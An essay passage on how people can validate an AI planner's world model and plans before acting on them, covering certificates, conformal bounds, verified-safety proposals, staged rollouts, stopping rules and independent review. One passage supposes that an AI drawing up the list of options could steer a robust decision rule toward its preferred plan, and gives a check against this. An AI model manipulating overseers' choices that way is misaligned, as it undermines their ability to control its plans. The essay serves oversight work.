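Support matters this much because an average can hide a large error about a rare action. Suppose one push makes up 96% of a robot's records and another makes up the other 4%, and the robot's model is exactly right about the common push but wrong by 0.5 about the rare one. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is only 0.10. But if the planner chooses the rare push for a predicted gain of 0.30, the result could be a loss of 0.20.

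CURE makes this comparison for every action on a fixed list. It certifies the model if no action on the list could beat the planner by more than a small tolerance.

### What to do when the certificate fails

CURE trains three versions of the model. The first learns from the data as they are, the second gives rare actions more weight, and the third also gives extra weight to the actions its planner prefers. If more than one version passes, CURE keeps the one with the largest margin.

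If none passes, CURE collects new data on the actions that are too rare. Suppose there are 1,000 records, and the developer's limits require each action to appear in at least 2% of them, or 20. An action with 3 records is 17 short, so it gets more of the new trials than an action that is 5 short.

When the predicted values of two well-supported actions are too close to separate, CURE runs more rollouts of both. This averages out random variation between rollouts but can't correct a mistake that occurs in every rollout.

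Kim and colleagues tested CURE on several tasks, including a simulated robot that pushes blocks across a table. They scaled regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random action averages 1. The 22% of decisions that passed had a regret of 0.06, against 0.38 for the rest. When they instead selected the 22% of decisions whose videos scored best on a standard measure of image quality, the regret was 0.49, worse than the 0.26 for the rest.

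Comparing more candidate actions helped only when enough of the records departed from the robot's default action. When 5% did, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 cut one version's regret from 0.39 to 0.18. When only 0.5% did, the standard model's regret stayed at about 0.75. Reweighting the data didn't help either, with all three versions at 0.72 or 0.73.

New data did help. With 300 new trials that CURE chose, regret fell from 0.73 to 0.29. With 300 more trials of the robot's usual behaviour, it fell only to 0.38. (Spreading the trials evenly over all actions gave 0.31, so most of the benefit came from trying rare actions at all.)

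This remedy is hardest to apply to a high-stakes plan, because nobody can flood a valley 17 more times to fill a gap in the records. The experiments with real robot video had a milder form of the same problem. The researchers couldn't go back and carry out the actions the robot hadn't taken, so they used another model to estimate the results.

The certificate is also conservative. It passed only 4% of decisions with low support and 37% of those with high support, so a failure often means that the evidence is thin rather than that the plan is bad. Most of the tests used a small model, but the pattern also held for a much larger published video generator, where regret was 0.016 for decisions that passed and 0.245 for the rest.

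### Why watching failures isn't enough

A plan can fail because of the planner, though people tend to blame the world model. Zhu and colleagues prove that an overseer who only watches the system can't always tell which one caused the failure.

In a reservoir version of the proof, the AI considers only the usual schedule and a small release. Its world model predicts that the reservoir will overflow either way, so the AI keeps the usual schedule, and every storm causes a flood that a large release would have prevented.

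If a small release would also have prevented the flood every time, the loss comes from the world model, because the same planner would have chosen that release with an accurate model. If a small release would never have worked, the loss comes from the planner, which didn't consider a large one. If it would have worked 40% of the time, the model accounts for 40% of the loss and the planner for 60%. In every case, the records show only that the usual schedule was followed and a flood occurred. Records of a thousand more floods wouldn't show how to divide the loss, and the safest estimate, an even split, can be wrong by half of the loss.

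The world model may even have been right about everything that happened, because its only mistake was about an action nobody tried. The way to find out is therefore to try the small release. In 400 pairs of artificial worlds built like this, such trials raised the share of correct attributions from 50%, the same as guessing, to 100%.

Large systems have more places where a fault can go unnoticed. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews 163 works and traces how errors in observation, memory, prediction, evaluation, execution or feedback can each lead to an unsafe decision.

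### A bound calibrated on past errors

Zhu and colleagues' method, Dual-Frontier, doesn't require anyone to assign blame. It adopts a plan only if

predicted advantage − bound on model error − sampling error > 0

The sampling error accounts for the limited number of rollouts used to make the prediction. The bound on model error comes from *conformal calibration*, which uses past errors to set a limit on the next one.

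Suppose the reservoir operator has 19 past cases in which the AI predicted a plan's advantage and the true advantage later became known. The operator sorts the 19 errors by size. If the next case is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest past error, which becomes the bound. This works whatever shape the distribution of errors has. (Dual-Frontier also widens the bound for predictions that look uncertain.)

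Suppose the 18th smallest error is £1.5 million and the sampling error is £0.2 million. A plan with a predicted advantage of £2 million passes with £0.3 million to spare. If the 18th smallest error were £3 million, the same plan would fail, and the operator would keep the usual schedule while collecting more evidence.

The method needs many cases when the stakes are high. With 19 cases, the operator can't get a 99% bound, because the next error has a 5% chance of being the largest of the 20. A 99% bound takes at least 99 cases, and a 99.9% bound takes at least 999.

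The cases are also hard to obtain. To learn a plan's true advantage, the operator must know what both it and the reference plan would have achieved in the same storm, but can carry out only one of them. A benchmark with known answers or a trusted simulator avoids this problem.

A valid bound on wrong adoptions applies to all the plans the AI submits, so the error rate among the adopted plans can be higher. If the rule wrongly adopts at most 5% of submitted plans and adopts 10% in total, up to half of the adopted plans could be no better than the reference plan.

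Zhu and colleagues' stricter certificate, which comes from auditing every action in every state, avoids this problem. But with only 16 states and four actions, their formula requires about 98,000 trials of each of the 64 state-action combinations to limit the error to 0.01 with 95% confidence. The possible error also grows with each step of a plan, so a long plan needs an even tighter limit.

### Results on tool use

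Zhu and colleagues tested Dual-Frontier on the small Llama agent that had done very badly when it accepted every change Qwen-AgentWorld suggested. They calibrated the bound on a fifth of the requests in each of three tool-use benchmarks and tested it on the rest.

| When the agent accepts the world model's suggestion | Average success |
|---|---|
| Never | 63.5% |
| Always | 50.8% |
| When repeated predictions agree | 80.1% |
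| When the predicted advantage is above zero | 84.6% |
| When it exceeds the sampling error | 87.3% |
| When it exceeds both the sampling error and the bound on model error (Dual-Frontier) | 91.6% |

Most of the improvement over accepting every suggestion comes from simply ignoring those that the world model doesn't predict will help. The calibrated bound adds another 4.3 points. A second agent, built on Qwen3-8B, reached 92.0%, up from 74.0% on its own.

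The suggestions that pass are still far from safe. Dual-Frontier accepted 57.6% of all suggestions for the Llama agent, and a score for the reliability lost through accepted suggestions averaged 28.2%, much better than the 78.9% for accepting everything. An overseer would still want that score near zero before relying on the rule for anything irreversible. Tool use also suits the method unusually well, since benchmarks supply hundreds of similar requests with known answers. Zhu and colleagues don't claim that their stricter certificate covers these results.

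### Proving that a plan is safe

CURE and Dual-Frontier take a learned model as it is and measure its errors. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI, because testers may miss a serious failure and conditions will change. It cites the example of bridges built in the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade. A better theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

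Their proposal has three parts. An explicit *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the AI or its plan meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier checks the plan it proposes.

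For the reservoir, the specification might be that no water goes over the dam during a three-day storm. Suppose the early release leaves room for 20 million cubic metres. According to the world model, at most 9 million flow in and at least 3 million flow out through the gates each day. The stored volume then rises by at most 6 million a day, or 18 million in total, so the plan meets the specification for every storm the model allows.

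But if 11 million flow in each day, the volume rises by 24 million and the reservoir overflows. The proof is valid, but it assumed a false limit on the inflow.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, checked against models that people have made |
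| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |

Most world models that robots and game-playing agents use today are at level 1. Reaching a higher level is difficult, and even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on details of human cells that nobody can derive from physics alone. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research priority but calls some of the approaches "challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a simplified, checkable version of their world model as they learn,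 with a measured error between the two.

### Whether the proof is only as good as the model

Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the objection that a proof inherits every error in the world model, and that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough.

They say that the world model should include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

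(1 − ε)ⁿ

With *ε* = 0.01, this is 90% for 10 steps but only 37% for 100. To reach 99% over 100 steps, *ε* has to be about 0.0001. The formula is a sensible way to carry the model's uncertainty into the guarantee, but it still requires a trustworthy figure for *ε*.

When probabilities are unavailable, the model can allow a range of behaviour, and the proof must then cover all of it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for people, because nobody can model them both accurately and understandably. The reservoir model, for example, could allow the staff any delay of up to three hours in opening a gate, instead of predicting when they will open it. A wider range makes the proof more trustworthy but harder to obtain, and if the model allows the staff to do anything at all, no plan will pass.

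Another reply is that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and in that case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because even if the AI could have such a model, people might be unable to extract or audit it. Causing harm may also take less knowledge than ruling it out. Someone who wants to flood the town only needs to know how to open the gates, while a safety proof has to cover every way a flood could happen.

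Their strongest reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and an explicit model at least lets people check them. In the reservoir example, a hydrologist can look at the limit of 9 million cubic metres a day and object to it, but nobody can do that with an assumption encoded in a network's billions of parameters.

### The British programme in 2026

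The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. Its goals were to show that AI could run systems such as power grids and supply chains under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its plans.

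The programme has since moved away from that aim. In November 2025 it cancelled its plan to fund a dedicated team to train AI for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page.

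Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the updated thesis of May 2026, also says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Ammann, who now directs the programme, expects it to end in late 2027 with open-source tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs together.

Software is the easier case because people designed the computer that the proof describes. In earlier US research, verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. A river or an economy has no design documents to check a model against. Ammann says that verifiers of climate, epidemic and economic models may have to check whether a model is consistent with itself rather than whether it is correct.

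Ammann also expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The programme therefore funds work on tools that reveal hidden assumptions and monitors that raise an alarm when new observations stop fitting the model.

### A predictor with nothing to gain

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, has been working on the separate problem of getting an AI to report its predictions honestly. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues make a safety argument for a design they call Scientist AI.

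The design separates "somebody claimed X" from "X is true" in the training data, so that the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people read its answers. Ordinary, inspectable code decides what to do with a prediction, and a guardrail blocks any answer or action that the predictor estimates would raise the risk of harm too much.

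This addresses the bank-run example, where either of two forecasts would come true if people saw it. The predictor has no incentive to get one forecast shown over the other. The surrounding code chooses between them by a published rule, such as showing the less harmful one.

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Causing a serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, and they argue that very few possible predictors would produce these by accident. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if the share were one in a million and training could increase it at most a hundredfold, the chance would be at most 1 in 10,000. They give reasons to think both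 factors are small. According to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), by LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, their paper also proposes experiments to test the assumptions. LawZero calls the argument a formal case and "not an absolute guarantee".

Even if the argument succeeds, it guarantees safety only relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, which may not reveal the danger. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether it would, and their argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes. An overseer with a working Scientist AI would have less reason to suspect that the AI was hiding its real predictions, but would still have to test whether those predictions were right.

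### A decision that a country makes once

Suppose a new virus is spreading abroad, and an AI proposes that a country close its borders for six weeks. The reference plan is to keep them open and test everyone who arrives. All three kinds of guarantee make assumptions that may not hold for this decision.

| Assumption | CURE | Dual-Frontier | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The options are fixed | Compares the planner with each action on a list | Compares one exact plan with one reference plan | Proves something about one exact plan or system |
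| No hidden confounders | Assumes this | Needs the true advantage of past plans, which records alone may not reveal | Needs a model with the right causes and effects |
| Test cases resemble future ones | Treats records as independent draws from one source | Treats past and future plans as interchangeable | Needs a limit on the model's error that still holds for the new plan |

A certificate for fully closing the borders doesn't cover ministers' other options, such as closing only the airports, exempting lorry drivers or waiting a week. A robot's push is over too quickly for anyone to change it, but a border closure may change after it begins, because neighbouring countries might close their own borders in response or firms might lobby for exemptions.

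A certificate doesn't detect hidden confounders. If the countries that closed their borders in past epidemics were mostly islands with few cases, for example, the records will make closure look more effective than it is. In the reservoir logs that left out the warning calls, overflows were 11.1 percentage points more common after a release, so an AI trained on those logs predicts a gain of 0.111 from never releasing water. Releases make up a quarter of the records, so missing support is about 2.3. Since the AI reproduces the recorded rates almost perfectly, its measured error might be 0.01. The certificate is then 0.111 − 0.01 × 2.3 = 0.088, so the policy clearly passes even though it actually doubles the number of overflows.

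A 99% conformal bound requires at least 99 comparable decisions. The records of 150 countries in one pandemic don't provide them, because the countries all faced the same virus and copied one another's policies. The AI's search also tends to select unusual plans, and past errors are a poor guide to how wrong the model will be about those.

No existing method can therefore certify that closing the borders is the better choice, but some narrower claims about the plan can be guaranteed. Suppose hospitals have 1,400 tonnes of oxygen in store. If they use at most 110 tonnes a day and domestic factories make at least 80, the stock falls by at most 30 tonnes a day, or 1,260 tonnes in six weeks, so the hospitals won't run out in that time even with no imports. Doctors and factory managers can say whether 110 and 80 are believable. If daily use rises to 120 tonnes, the government will know that the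 guarantee no longer holds and that the oxygen could run out after 35 days.

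## Acting on a plan when validation is incomplete

A government that can guarantee its oxygen supply, but not the effect of closing its borders, still has to respond to the virus. It can refuse the AI's plan, restrict the plan to what the evidence supports, carry it out in stages, or look for another plan that works acceptably well under every model the evidence hasn't ruled out.

Refusing a plan means carrying out the reference plan, and the case for doing that also depends on predictions. A reservoir operator who keeps to the usual schedule because nobody has validated the AI is assuming that the storm won't cause an overflow. Refusal is fairly safe when people have followed the reference plan for years under similar conditions. Governments don't have that experience when the reference plan is to keep borders open to a new virus.

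Restricting a plan can limit the loss whichever model is right. Suppose the AI still puts the chance of an overflow at 12%, while the hydrologists' equations put it at 7%. Releasing a fifth of the water costs £10 million and prevents the overflow, while releasing a tenth costs £5 million and prevents half of the overflows. If the AI is right, the expected cost is £12 million for the usual schedule, £11 million for the small release and £10 million for the large one. If the hydrologists are right, the figures are £7 million, £8.5 million and £10 million. The small release is never the best choice, but it is at most £1.5 million worse than the best, while the usual schedule can be £2 million worse and the large release £3 million. The small release also keeps the reservoir closer than the large one does to the levels in the records, where the operator has been able to test both models.

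### Plans that work under every model

Robust decision making is a method for choosing plans when people can't agree on a model or on the probabilities. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) present it in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* as an alternative to planning for a single best estimate of the future. Analysts test a plan under many combinations of assumptions and look for the ones in which it fails. They then change the plan to cope with those conditions, or decide which early signs to watch for and how to respond. Analysts need the models only to find how a plan might fail, which is the easier use that Parker described. Lempert (2025) argues in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that seeking predictions can be "counterproductive and sometimes dangerous" for problems like climate change.

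In an invented version of the border decision, three models have passed the tests. Models 1 and 2 differ slightly in how fast the virus spreads. Model 3 also includes supplies, and predicts that a full closure will keep lorry drivers away and leave hospitals short of medicines. The results are in billions of pounds, relative to keeping the borders open and testing everyone who arrives.

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Worst result | Largest regret |
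|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: close all borders | 10 | 8 | −20 | −20 | 23 |
| B: close the airports, let lorry drivers in | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Status quo: stay open and test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A plan's regret under a model is how far it falls short of the best plan under that model. Under model 3, the best plan is B, which scores 3, while A scores −20, so A's regret is 3 − (−20) = 23. The *minimax regret* rule picks the plan whose largest regret across the models is smallest, which here is B.

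The worst-case rule, which picks the plan with the best worst result, would also pick B here, but it is more cautious. If B lost 1 under model 3 instead of gaining 3, minimax regret would still pick B, while the worst-case rule would switch to the status quo, giving up a gain of 6 or 7 under the other models to avoid a loss of 1.

Expected value needs a probability for each model. Let *p* be the probability of model 3, and split the rest evenly between models 1 and 2. Then

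value of A = 9(1 − p) − 20p = 9 − 29p

value of B = 6.5(1 − p) + 3p = 6.5 − 3.5p

These are equal when *p* = 2.5/25.5, or about 10%. So the government doesn't need a precise probability for model 3, only a judgement about whether it is above or below 10%. (If ministers had compared A only with the status quo, A would have looked better up to a probability of about 31%.)

*What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) defines robustness as trading a small decrease in expected performance for a large improvement in the worst cases. If model 3 has a probability of 5%, choosing B over A lowers the expected value by about £1.2 billion and improves the worst result by £23 billion, a trade many people would accept.

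The method depends on someone inventing a plan like B. Without B, minimax regret would choose the status quo, whose largest regret is 10, over A, whose largest regret would be 20. In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) compared robust rules with expected utility and the precautionary principle, using a simulated lake that suddenly fills with algae if pollution passes an unknown level. They found robust strategies preferable when a possible catastrophe was deeply uncertain and there were many policies to choose from.

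### Objections to robust rules

Minimax regret ignores how likely the models are, so it picks B even if model 3 has a probability of one in a million. If that probability is 1%, B is worth about £2.2 billion less than A on average, and a government that made a hundred such decisions would give up more than £220 billion. The caution is easier to defend for a decision that a country makes once, especially if it could not recover from the worst result. But expected value requires probabilities, and *Risk Management and Climate Change* (Kunreuther, Heal and colleagues, 2012) points out that studies rarely agree on the ones needed for climate policy.

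The result also depends on which models people admit. Suppose an official adds a model 4, in which neighbouring countries retaliate and both A and B lose 15. The largest regrets are then 23 for A, 15 for B and 10 for the status quo, so the rule picks the status quo. People can imagine a disaster for almost any plan, and if every imagined disaster counts, the rule will often favour doing nothing. If the official instead drops model 3, A is best under every remaining model. The overseer should therefore set the conditions for admitting a model before anyone sees which plan it favours. Two reasonable conditions are that the model fits the known outcomes about as well as the others do and that somebody can explain how the harm would happen.

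A more surprising weakness is that adding a plan the rule rejects can change which plan it picks. Suppose plan C gains 31 under model 1, gains nothing under model 2, and loses 30 under model 3. Its largest regret is 33, so the rule rejects it. But C raises the best result under model 1 to 31, which raises B's largest regret to 24 while A's stays at 23, so the rule now picks A instead of B. An AI that draws up the list of plans could steer the decision this way, deliberately or not. Overseers can guard against this by repeating the calculation with each rejected plan left out.

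I would trust the 10% figure more than any of the rules, since ministers can use it to see what they disagree about. None of this helps if all three models share a fault, and B's gain of 3 under model 3 is only a prediction.

### Finding out before committing

The government may not have to choose between A and B yet if it can first learn whether model 3 is right. Suppose model 3 has a 20% chance of being right, and closing one port for a week would show whether the lorry drivers stay away. Without the trial, the best choice is B, with an expected value of £5.8 billion. With the trial, the government can choose A if model 3 is wrong and B if it is right, which raises the expected value to £7.8 billion (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3). The trial is therefore worth doing if it costs less than £2 billion, including the harm from a week's delay.

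Facts about the present are often the easiest to check. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) describes an agent that keeps facts it has checked in its environment separate from its world model's predictions. If the agent has to cool an apple and put it in the microwave, it needs to know where the apple is and whether the microwave is open. When a prediction is close to fifty-fifty or very uncertain, the agent checks the environment. When the agent has high confidence in a prediction, it may use the prediction to discard candidate plans, but it commits to a plan only if every fact the plan needs has been checked or follows logically from checked facts. It also bases its predictions only on checked facts, so that it doesn't build one prediction on another.

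Let *εᵢ* be the chance that check *i* gives a wrong answer. Then

P(plan is feasible) ≥ 1 − Σ εᵢ

With ten checks that are each wrong 1% of the time, the plan has at least a 90% chance of being feasible. This bound doesn't depend on the world model's error rate, because a wrong prediction can make the agent discard a good plan but not approve a bad one.

However, the guarantee assumes that the agent knows what its actions do. That assumption is reasonable for opening a microwave. The reservoir operator can check on Monday whether the gates work, whether the campsite is empty and how wet the ground is, but cannot confirm then how the river will respond on Thursday. Some checks also have side effects, since testing a spillway gate releases water.

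The experiments used only simulated tasks. On 134 household tasks, the agent succeeded 98.7% of the time, against 98.3% for the best earlier agent, a difference of about half a task. Removing the final check raised the failure rate from 2% to 9%, which is a more useful result. The agent succeeded 88% of the time in the first round and reached its high score only after several rounds of learning from its own failures. The first-round rate is the better guide to a plan that gets one chance.

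### Reversible steps and stopping rules

After checking the facts, the overseer can put the reversible steps first. If the storm is five days away and the full release takes three, the operator has two days to release a little water, compare the river with the AI's prediction and look into any difference. If the storm is three days away, every pause leaves the reservoir fuller when the rain starts. The overseer should find the point of no return in the rollout and try to get the most informative observations before it.

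People who have started a plan tend to explain away bad news, so the overseer should write down beforehand the conditions for stopping the plan. A usable stopping rule specifies a quantity, a limit, a time and a person with the authority to act. For example, if the river at the town bridge is above 2.7 metres at noon on Tuesday, the duty engineer closes the gates.

The limits for stopping a plan have to allow for ordinary variation. Suppose the operator takes 20 independent readings and stops the plan if any of them falls outside the AI's 95% range. Even if the model is perfect, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To bring that down to 5%, each reading can have at most about a 1 in 400 chance of triggering a stop. This requires wider limits, so the operator will take longer to notice a real error.

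Stopping a plan partway can also do harm. A hospital that has moved half its records to a new computer system may be worse off than with either system alone. The overseer should therefore ask the AI to predict what would happen if the plan were stopped at each stage, and test those predictions like any others.

### Running the new system beside the old one

If a system will be used repeatedly, the overseer can run it alongside the existing one before relying on it. ECMWF, the European weather centre, began publishing experimental forecasts from its own AI model in 2023. It made the model operational in February 2025 and kept its physics-based model running. Forecasters could compare both models' forecasts with the actual weather every day, and could still use the older model when the new one did badly.

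Running the AI alongside the usual schedule works less well for a planner, because as long as staff follow that schedule, the records can't show what the AI's releases would have done. But it would at least show how often the AI proposes something that alarms experienced staff, and they could ask why before acting on it.

### Plans that cannot be staged

Some plans have no reversible first step. An engineered insect that can breed, for example, may be impossible to recall once released. Other plans work only as a whole. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, every driver had to change at once. A small trial of a currency devaluation would lead people to move their money before the full devaluation. In a lake with an unknown pollution threshold, nine harmless increases in pollution are little evidence that the tenth will be harmless. And if a plan's damage takes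 twenty years to appear, the early stages won't reveal it.

Redesigning the plan sometimes helps. For example, scientists could release sterile insects before fertile ones to learn how far the insects fly, though this wouldn't show how an engineered gene would spread. When redesign doesn't help, the overseer has to decide using evidence gathered beforehand, and should require stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. The argument for giving up some expected value to avoid the worst result is also strongest in this case, because nobody will be able to correct the mistake.

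### Independent reviewers

People who want a plan to go ahead are poor judges of the evidence for it. The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, addressed this problem in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get something done about them.

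Effective challenge requires incentives, competence and influence. At the reservoir, the reviewers' pay shouldn't depend on the release going ahead, they should know enough about both rivers and neural networks to find a serious mistake, and they must be able to keep the gates shut. Influence is probably the easiest to lose when an AI plans quickly, since the water may be gone before the reviewers report. The supervisors also warned that a model's users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, as with a minister who already wants to close the borders and so won't search hard for model 3.

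The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, replaced SR 11-7. It keeps the principle of effective challenge and also covers cases where a bank urgently needs a model before validation is finished. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, explain them to the relevant people, and consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing.

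In November, the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess those systems. It suggests basing controls on the consequences of failure and on how much the AI may do by itself, rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), reversibility is also a relevant factor, and this framework isn't enforceable either. Banks therefore have a well-developed idea of independent review, but neither document requires them to apply it to an AI that plans.

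### Assurance cases and guards

Reviewers need specific claims to challenge, and an assurance case provides them. It is a structured argument, with evidence, for a claim about a system. The claim that the early release won't endanger people at the campsite might rest on three narrower ones: the river will stay below 3 metres, the gates will close within ten minutes of an order, and wardens will clear the site by noon. A reviewer can then ask what happens if a gate jams open, and the operator has to find evidence or change the plan.

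In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) favour an approach in which such a case requires the people who build and assess a critical system to understand almost completely how it works and what could go wrong. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, and tests can cover only a fraction of the situations it might meet. They therefore recommend finding a way to assure the world model itself or, in the meantime, guarding the system with a simpler model that engineers can assure.

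Their example is automatic emergency braking in a self-driving car. It needs only a simple sensor and a few equations for the car's motion, and engineers can assure it for a narrow set of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. But it may brake unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding another learned system, with a different model, between the car's main system and the brakes. If the main system identifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the added system can change lanes early so the emergency brakes don't have to engage.

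A guard at the reservoir could calculate the river's level at the campsite from the gate openings and block any opening that would raise it above 3 metres. This could prevent one harm, but it wouldn't check whether the release was a good idea. If the guard used figures from the AI's world model, though, that model's errors would also affect the guard's calculation.

Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend continuously comparing a system's predictions with its sensor readings and treating a large gap as a reason to switch to slower reasoning or another model. As with the robot on the slippery floor, this helps only if the system can still stop or slow down.

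### Buyers who depend on the seller

A public agency that buys a planning system may be unable to check it. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for assessing a world model for safety-critical use. Earlier video benchmarks measured how good the output looked. Newer ones test physical common sense or usefulness to robots, but a model can score well on them and still be poor at physical reasoning.

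Their example of a dependent buyer is an agency that wants a self-driving shuttle. The agency needs to know how the shuttle handles rare and dangerous situations, and simulation is often the only practical way to test many of them. But the most useful simulator is often the vendor's own, because it relies on private details of the shuttle's sensors and known faults. The agency then can't tell a robust shuttle from one that does well only under conditions the vendor selected. If the vendor also trained the shuttle in that simulator, a single error can spoil both the training and the test. For example, if the simulator understates skidding in the rain, the shuttle will learn to drive too fast in the rain and still score well.

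Zhang and colleagues recommend that independent evaluators choose the test conditions as well as run the tests, that agencies be allowed to examine the vendor's simulator, and that regulators keep requiring rigorous field tests until better methods exist. They also call for a time-stamped record of what a system perceived, inferred and did, so that people can reconstruct an accident. The institute has received money from Nvidia and Google, and Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the brief, runs World Labs. Their conclusion about benchmarks is not favorable to those companies, which makes it somewhat more credible.

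The Federal Reserve likewise accepts that vendors may not give banks their code or data, but still advises banks to validate vendor models and compare their output with real results. A buyer can do some of this without the vendor's help. The reservoir operator, for example, could test the AI on storm records that the vendor has never seen.

The brief also warns that an agency that relies on a system for long enough can lose the ability to do the work without it. The agency would then have no old system to run alongside the new one for comparison, and nobody to take over when a stopping rule applies.

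### Questions for the validation record

Someone who investigates the plan later, perhaps because it went wrong, should be able to find the answers to these questions in the record:

- What exactly was the plan, what would people have done without it, and who chose the time span and the outcomes that counted?
- Which predictions did the plan depend on, and how wrong could each have been before another plan was better?
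- How did the overseer obtain the AI's predictions, and what suggests that the plan really relied on them?
- Which outcomes did the overseer use to test them, and could the model have seen those outcomes before?
- Which conditions in the plan went beyond the training data, and how did the model do when the developer withheld similar cases?
- What evidence was there about the effects of the planned actions, as opposed to forecasts of what would happen anyway?
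- Which other models ran the same plans, what data or assumptions did they share with the AI's model, and why did the overseer leave any out?
- How many plans did the AI compare, and did a model that played no part in the search score the winner?
- If there was a certificate, what did it assume, and who checked those assumptions?
- Which observations would have stopped the plan, who was watching for them, and what would have happened to a half-finished plan?
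- Who reviewed the evidence, who paid them, and did they have the power to stop the plan?
- What did nobody know when the plan went ahead, and who decided to accept that risk?
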